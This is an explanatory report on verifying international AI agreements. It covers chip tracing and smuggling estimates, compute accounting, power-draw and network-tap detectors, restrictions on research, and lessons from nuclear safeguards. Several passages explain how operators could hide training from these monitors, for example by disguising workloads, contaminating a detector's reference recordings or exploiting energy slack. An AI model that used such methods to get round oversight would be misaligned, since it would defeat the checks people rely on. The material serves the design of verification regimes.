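Sales records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

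Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership without tracing individual chips, and its total of 15.7 million appears to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that analysts divided Nvidia's revenue among its largest customers using company disclosures, outside estimates and capital spending figures. The results show who owns the chips but not where they are. Chipmakers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, can be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

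An accounting mistake shows how uncertain the remainder is. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the supposed upper bound on hidden chips.

Treaty inspectors could have better records than Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect buyers' names from chip sellers and share inventories with international inspectors. They argue that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. A suspected state may be unable to block access to sales records as it could block access to a building, because that access depends on the sellers and their governments.

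### What concealment changes

Most of the figures for satellites and electricity assume that the owner isn't trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if an owner is, nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say researchers have not studied concealment enough to be sure.

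*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that this is technically feasible but would be very hard to operate, because large training runs currently need frequent hands-on repairs. Investigators would have the best chance of detecting the cluster during construction, when the owner would need pressure vessels from one of a few manufacturers and power cables laid by ships that broadcast their positions.

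A mine or an excavated cavern would be much easier to repair than an underwater site, and the owner could disguise the work as mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building would be simpler still, because equipment could arrive in normal deliveries and staff could come and go without attracting notice. Once running, such a building may be easier to find than an underwater site because it has to release its heat, but its construction would attract much less attention.

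An owner could also hide chips inside a declared data centre, where cooling towers and high electricity use would not raise suspicion. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking AI data centres for hidden rooms.

These gaps matter more under some proposed limits than others. A hidden cluster would need tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to break the ban on large training runs in *A Narrow Path* within a year. But 100 H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 290 days, and they would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. No physical method that Koopmanschap and Barten examined can reliably identify a site that small, let alone one with just over 16 chips, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues want monitoring.

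Undeclared data centres will become harder to find as chips improve, because satellites and meters detect heat and power, not computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 three years later with the same cooling equipment. Capacity also depends on the type of chip. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents, compared with about 11,800 at Colossus 2, a much larger data centre in Memphis, based on Epoch AI's figures. Owners may also learn to split a training run among small sites connected by slow links, so that no single building is large enough to notice.

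### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to monitor than those already sold because production depends on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced processors. Inspectors can start at these companies' factories, whereas chips already sold could be in any of thousands of buildings.

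Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track each chip from manufacture, through testing and packaging, to installation in a monitored facility, with a registry of every chip's location. The parties would by default refuse any transfer outside the system and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Someone might still steal chips in transit, and a small theft matters more under a strict limit. A secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible today. A secret factory may become feasible if simpler chips are enough to break the rules, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

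If tracking worked, the hidden stock of chips could not grow, so inspectors would have to search for it only once, when the agreement began. The stock could still become more dangerous as better training methods reduced the compute needed to train a given model.

Tracking that relied on Nvidia and TSMC would miss chips made in China, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected output of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. But Horinger alone has enough Huawei chips to exceed 10^24 FLOP within hours.

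### What smuggling cases show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and attempts to evade those controls provide the best real-world test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute but only 3 per cent of the world's. A leak of that size could matter a great deal to a treaty, because it would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

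Indictments and press reports cover less than half of that total, roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The accusations are largely unproven, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing processors reached China.

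To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and possibly as little as 10 per cent or as much as 80. This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave a total of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second calculation, from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gave about 700,000. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025), estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, and cited news reports of tens to hundreds of thousands that year. Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from that study, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

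Comparing countries' customs records can reveal smuggling that no single shipment would. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can also differ for reasons other than smuggling. Finding the individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data, worth about $13.4 million. It also found at least 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

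According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, contradicted him. Quartz also reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts.

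Tracking also depends on the countries that chips pass through. Malaysia's trade minister confirmed that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it receives (Fortune, 2025). He set up a task force, but the United States could not inspect Malaysian warehouses on its own authority.

Selling these chips is legal inside China today, and the authorities there have little reason to stop it. A treaty that included China would remove that obstacle, but the buyer could still be a government. Investigators found many of the known cases through dealers' advertisements and contracts published by universities, and a secret state programme would produce neither.

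## Checking what declared data centres are doing

A state that has declared all its data centres still has to convince its rivals that none of them is training a forbidden model, which nobody can tell by looking at the building. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

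Data centre owners have good reasons to keep code and data secret. An inspector who can read a model's weights can copy them, customers expect their requests to stay private, and armies and intelligence agencies may be using the same chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that showing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure. Chemical weapons inspectors face a similar conflict and let the host shield unrelated secrets during a visit.

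A developer can show that it trained a permitted model by producing the model, but to show that it trained nothing else, it must account for all the time its chips had available. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator registers what its chips did, inspectors test whether the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

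### One inspection, from declaration to comparison

Most later designs build on Shavit's, so the inspection described here follows his, with additions from newer work. No agreement provides for one yet.

Checks begin with a declaration in which the operator lists its chips by serial number and states what they did during the period, such as training a named model, answering customers or standing idle. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 300,000 chip-days. If the declared work accounts for 270,000 of them, the remaining 30,000 are enough for slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest proposed ban. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip-day, including those lost to breakdowns.

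At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the piece of the model's weights in its memory and calculates a hash of that copy. The timing is random because an operator who knew it in advance could load harmless weights just before each copy. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate it, and any change to the file produces a different string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Inspectors therefore receive the hash without seeing the weights, which stay with the operator. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.

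Inspectors then choose chips at random. They either visit the site or have the servers shipped to a neutral one, where they confirm the serial numbers, read the stored hashes of model weights and look for tampering. Shavit doesn't rely on remote reports alone because somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, though most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. For each hash, the operator must produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights.

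The transcript could be a forgery, so inspectors must test it. Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original. Instead, they can start from one saved version of the weights, feed in the recorded data and check whether they get the next saved version. The operator could rig its own computers to produce a match, and the inspectors could use theirs to steal the model. The rerun therefore needs a separate data centre that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

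Comparing the results is difficult because chips round numbers at every step, and not all chips round them the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured the gap between recalculated and expected weights and found that it widened as the rerun segment got longer. Shorter segments give a closer match but require the operator to stop and calculate hashes more often. Accepting approximate matches also gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat undetected.

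Researchers have made more progress with inference, the running of a finished model. *DiFR* (2025) reliably detected a wrongly configured model by comparing batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When it also compared the model's internal calculations, a single token could be enough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removed the rounding problem in some cases by reproducing outputs exactly, even imitating one Nvidia chip in software on another. This method requires the operator to record enough detail about its set-up and to avoid certain functions that add numbers in an unpredictable order. It has not yet been shown to work for training.

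A match shows that the record is genuine. Software in the trusted data centre can then check the record against the rules, for instance by adding up the compute or testing the finished model. But a genuine record contains only what the operator knew to declare. In July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have declared that its chips were running a cybersecurity test, and a foreign inspector would have learned nothing about the message board from that declaration.

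### How many checks are enough

Inspectors do not have to rerun everything. Suppose they divide the recorded work into segments, a share f of which is forbidden, and check n segments at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on permitted work, so all n do so with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one forbidden segment is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the work is forbidden, inspectors who check 300 segments have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one forbidden segment. The probability of missing the forbidden work in all 300 checks is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

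| Forbidden share | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the total amount of work, so 300 checks are as effective for a billion segments as for a hundred thousand. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues apply the same formula to records of network traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were misreported, 3,200 checks would detect this with 96 per cent confidence.

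Larger fleets also require more chip examinations, because a forbidden run of a given length takes up a smaller share of the fleet. Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. An owner of 1,000 chips would face seven examinations a year, an owner of 100,000 would face 771, and a world stock of 10 million would need about 77,000. For a run of 3 x 10^23 FLOP, the world stock would need 2.4 million. The 90 per cent chance applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. Inspectors can compensate by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit.

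Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors could police runs of 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate is still fairly realistic, because his assumed stock equals 30 million H100s and Epoch AI recently counted about 20 million chips. It doesn't include the people who would run the trusted data centre.

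The 95 per cent figure depends on conditions that an operator will try to break. Inspectors can sample only from recorded work, so they never select chips that are exempt or in an undeclared facility. Shavit would initially leave some chips unmonitored because he found no straightforward way to tell training from other jobs that use AI chips, such as climate modelling.

The samples must also be unpredictable and independent. Three hundred segments from one rack on one afternoon may reveal little more than a single check. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, which lowers the share of forbidden activity at each site. If that share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 300 checks at one site have only a 26 per cent chance of catching anything. Shavit proposes sampling all owners as if they were one, which would cost much more.

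The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise forbidden work whenever they check it. If a well-forged transcript passes half the time, the chance of detecting forbidden work in 300 checks falls from 95 per cent to 78. Honest work can also fail the comparison. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 300 checks of a fully compliant operator would produce three false accusations on average.

### Six ways to watch

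Inspectors need evidence that the register is complete, which rerunning declared work cannot provide. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each layer could eventually detect violations without the others, so an operator would have to defeat all six at once to hide a violation.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
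|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of its activity | Chipmakers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Physical sensors | Meters show whether declared work explains the power used | Needs a trusted cluster for reruns, and the sensors have to be made and installed |
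| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The scheme draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a run could break a ban set at 10^24 FLOP and still be too small for the scheme to cover.

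Security features in chips could give the most exact account of what a data centre is doing, and some already exist to protect customers' data. Shavit's snapshots are one example of this approach. But inspectors must trust whoever designed and made the chip. A state may suspect that a rival's chipmaker has built in a way to switch off the log, and nobody can repair such a flaw once the chip has left the factory.

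A network tap monitors a data centre's cables instead of relying on its chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed one to sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic, and inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a trusted facility. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that they received only hashes. To stop the operator from smuggling out messages, the tap would adjust the timing of data packets and fill their spare fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate.

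The device is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make the results of secret work hard to get out of the building, but would not make the work itself harder to do. Messages could also still get through hidden in customers' requests, which can contain any text.

A cruder measure would limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. This would hinder training across many groups, which requires them to exchange large updates constantly, but the chips could still send users written answers, which contain little data. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising and give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links between groups. The limit would work less well if developers learned to train over slow links, which Harack and colleagues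 assume they will.

### What power measurements reveal

During training, chips repeatedly calculate how to improve the model and then write the new weights. The second step draws less power, so power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. An instrument that detects this pattern could catch undeclared training without reading any data.

The cheapest way to monitor a chip is to use its built-in counters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second, including those for power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier averaged 98 per cent accuracy across 20 ways of disguising training, but it caught only 43 per cent of cases that used the hardest to detect. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

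Inspectors can avoid that weakness by using their own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports on 1,610 five-second recordings from a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

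The researchers then tried four disguises. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them, although it had been given no examples of the disguise in question. The fourth disguise trains only a small add-on to a model and scatters the updates among ordinary answers. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, but returned to at least 98 per cent when the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, whether or not they were detected.

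*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns the pattern of declared work, rather than the pattern of training, and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared answers, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

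At that rate, 10,000 chips, each with its own detector, would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour answering requests.

A dishonest operator could make Kimpson's detector miss hidden training by training a model while inspectors recorded examples of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level cut detection of the best-hidden run to zero, without causing extra alarms that might have revealed the tampering. Testing the detector on known training would probably miss the problem too, because at this level of contamination it still flagged ordinary training almost every time. Inspectors would have to watch the reference recording and make sure the operator ran only the declared work. Kimpson did not test the scattered add-on training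 that had caused problems in earlier studies, or an operator that adapts to the detector.

Putting a probe on every chip would be laborious, so inspectors might prefer one power meter for the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole site. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and a meter that takes two readings a second can follow this cycle even when the cycle's speed drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

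Only one of eight disguises worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. This is encouraging, because a limit on compute is more effective when cheating uses more of it. But the power traces came from a computer model, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

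### How much work a power meter can miss

Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter might seem to limit how much work a chip can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much escapes. The weakness is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the data and the number format, and the operator chooses both. Ignoring the limit on time, the most that an operator can hide is:

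hidden operations = ((r_high − r_low) × D + S) / r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use. S is the uncertainty about the chip's background consumption, and r_hidden is the energy a hidden operation uses. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and the least energy-intensive hidden 8-bit operation used 0.51. If inspectors allow for the high figure but the operator runs its declared work at the low one, each declared operation leaves enough energy for two hidden ones.

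Time also limits how much undeclared work a chip can do. In the worst case for inspectors, declared work occupies the chip for 42 per cent of the period. The chip can run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the other 58 per cent it could in theory complete up to 1.16 times as many operations as it could in the whole period at 16 bits. When the researchers built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy, the cheating runs hid up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The true worst case lies between these two figures.

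Rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware would show how much energy it really uses. This would lower the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.34 if inspectors also knew the chip's clock speed, which affects energy use, but nobody has a deployable way to observe it. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the ceiling to 0.059 by adding further assumptions, including one about what kind of work the operator would hide.

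Even that best case may be too loose for a strict treaty. Nobody has shown that the same share would apply to a site with 10,000 H100s, but if it did, the hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take 54 years.

### Cameras and resident inspectors

All this equipment needs guarding, because an operator could run an extra cable past a network tap, unclamp a probe or swap a chip between visits. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody is monitoring the site physically, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probes to need continuous supervision.

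Cameras pointed at the cables, doors and server racks could record such interference, and resident inspectors could investigate it and compare the chips in the racks with the declared list. Neither would reveal what the chips are calculating, which limits their usefulness but makes them easier for a host to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, and a foreign official living beside a military computing cluster would be far less welcome. Baker and colleagues also propose putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures, which engineers still have to design and manufacture.

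### What is ready, and how long the rest would take

The measures that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement and think interviews would need little preparation, but they say it is unclear how effective either would be. They expect operators to be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially, and they give no date for when that might happen.

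Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres and set up at least one data centre that all of them had examined and that could run checks without exposing secrets. They assume difficult conditions, in which training spreads across small sites, better methods quickly reduce the compute needed, and the rules have to cover secret military and intelligence work. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after the same effort.

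The experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that five years is possible but do not confirm it. The current probes worked well on single chips, but the tests of a whole site used simulated data. Nobody has published a test on a working data centre whose operator was trying to cheat, or built the shared data centre that the reruns depend on. Agreeing on that centre may be harder than building it, because each side would have to let the other examine everything in it, down to the chips.

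A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on chip counts, rough accounting of power use, site visits and people willing to talk. These could expose a large, long violation that involved many staff. They would offer much less assurance against a small team using a few hundred chips.

### Checking restrictions on research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as compute, because better training methods would otherwise make its limits less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper, examines how states might enforce research restrictions but leaves open which research to ban.

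Research leaves far fewer traces than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and inspectors could not reliably find clusters that small. Researchers can also write a new idea in a notebook or share it in conversation, and rerunning declared work would not reveal it.

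Inspectors do have some advantages. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the most capable models must eventually test its ideas at a scale that is easier to detect. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Most companies and researchers also obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort devoted to this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

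He lists 28 possible measures, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them. Eight target secret projects. These include asylum for informants and their families, and whistleblower rewards modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also obtain search warrants, perhaps from a judge accepted by the host country. Other suggestions are sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

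Another 12 apply to organisations that admit to doing related work. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, researchers could register their plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could sign regular statements that no banned work was under way. Software could monitor researchers' work devices. An AI model could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would. Inspectors would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had manipulated the model.

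The remaining measures concern declared chips, the spread of restricted methods, and the spread of AI systems that can do research. Inspectors could, for example, look for new methods in training runs or search people's questions to AI models for signs of forbidden research. They could also test finished models for improvements that the declared methods do not explain. Testing models is less intrusive because it examines a product instead of a person, but it works only after the research has succeeded, and only on models that inspectors can obtain.

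Most of these measures involve monitoring people, rather than mainly machines as in compute accounting. They would expose private messages, unfinished ideas and ordinary scientific work to officials, and a government could use the same powers against critics or commercial rivals. Inspectors would also have to judge what a piece of research is for, even though the same efficiency improvement might lower the cost of a permitted medical model and make a forbidden one feasible on a smaller cluster.

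AI systems may soon do much of the work of AI research themselves, and people would have fewer grounds to object to inspectors monitoring software than to inspectors monitoring scientists. But software is easy to copy, and a model able to do research on consumer hardware would be harder to find than a human team.

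## What nuclear, chemical and biological inspections show

Treaty inspectors have worked in nuclear plants since the 1960s and in chemical plants since 1997, but none has visited an AI data centre. Proposals for overseeing AI usually borrow from the nuclear example. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for similarly strict rules, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

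### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members that make this promise must also let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use, through accounting and inspections called safeguards.

Nuclear inspections begin with a declaration in which the state reports what nuclear material it holds and where, and describes the layout of each plant. It must send plans for a new plant before any nuclear material arrives, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put cameras.

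Operators then keep accounts much as a shop keeps track of its stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If staff find only 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because material sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect, but they add up in plants that process large amounts of powder or liquid. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would amount to 80 kg. Sealed fuel assemblies are easier to track, since inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers.

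Inspectors use seals to tell whether anyone has opened a container and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved it, so they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. During an inspection, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count or measure a sample of the material, and check that the seals are intact.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

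| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Either material in a compound, such as an oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

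These times determine how often inspectors should visit. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule that inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time it would take to convert the material, although they may take longer in a state where they have found no sign of undeclared activity. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

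A state could take that amount all at once, which interim visits are meant to catch, or gradually over a year, which the annual material balance is meant to catch. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant while inspectors are in the building. A data centre operator could try the same methods with chips.

The IAEA's safeguards system is fairly small. The agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021 and, by its own count, worked at over 1,300 sites in 2024. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

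Money is a persistent problem for the IAEA. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) complains that members had not paid €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed to the regular budget for 2025. The full assessment is therefore somewhat above €370 million, and it has to cover safeguards as well as nuclear safety and development work. The IAEA said in a 2020 brochure that funding for safeguards had not kept pace with demand, and the EU expects the cost to rise as states build more nuclear plants.

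### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all accounted for. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had not visited.

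Part of the programme used huge electromagnets to separate uranium, a method from the 1940s that most specialists considered obsolete. Outsiders looking for modern centrifuges could easily overlook it. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a site, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads.

Iraq also planned to divert nuclear material that inspectors knew about. In August 1990 it began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish between two inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the project, and inspectors learned of it only in 1995.

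Inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but the greater danger was that they were incomplete. In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme, called 93+2, to check both correctness and completeness. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority, which states agreed on in 1997 in a model text called the Additional Protocol.

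A state that accepts the protocol has to report its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, relevant research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and the use of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places to resolve questions, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also swab surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, where analysts can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium years after the work that produced them.

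With the protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without it, the agency generally confirms only that declared material remains in peaceful use. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the reforms since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards and say they made the system much more effective.

But states can refuse the protocol. By May 2023, 135 of the treaty's non-nuclear members had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 until February 2021, when it stopped in response to the United States' withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. Some states with little nuclear material still have an old exemption from most checks, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion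 about them.

An AI treaty should probably include broad declarations and short-notice visits from the start. After the discoveries in Iraq, countries took six years to agree on these reforms to nuclear inspections. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 700-fold over six years.

### When inspectors lose access

Iran has been the hardest recent test of the reformed system. The IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had never credibly explained undeclared material and activities at three locations. It judged that all three had belonged to an organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

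The agency knew more about Iran's declared stock. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports the agency's estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

On 13 June 2025, inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. Its ambassador to the IAEA said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action.

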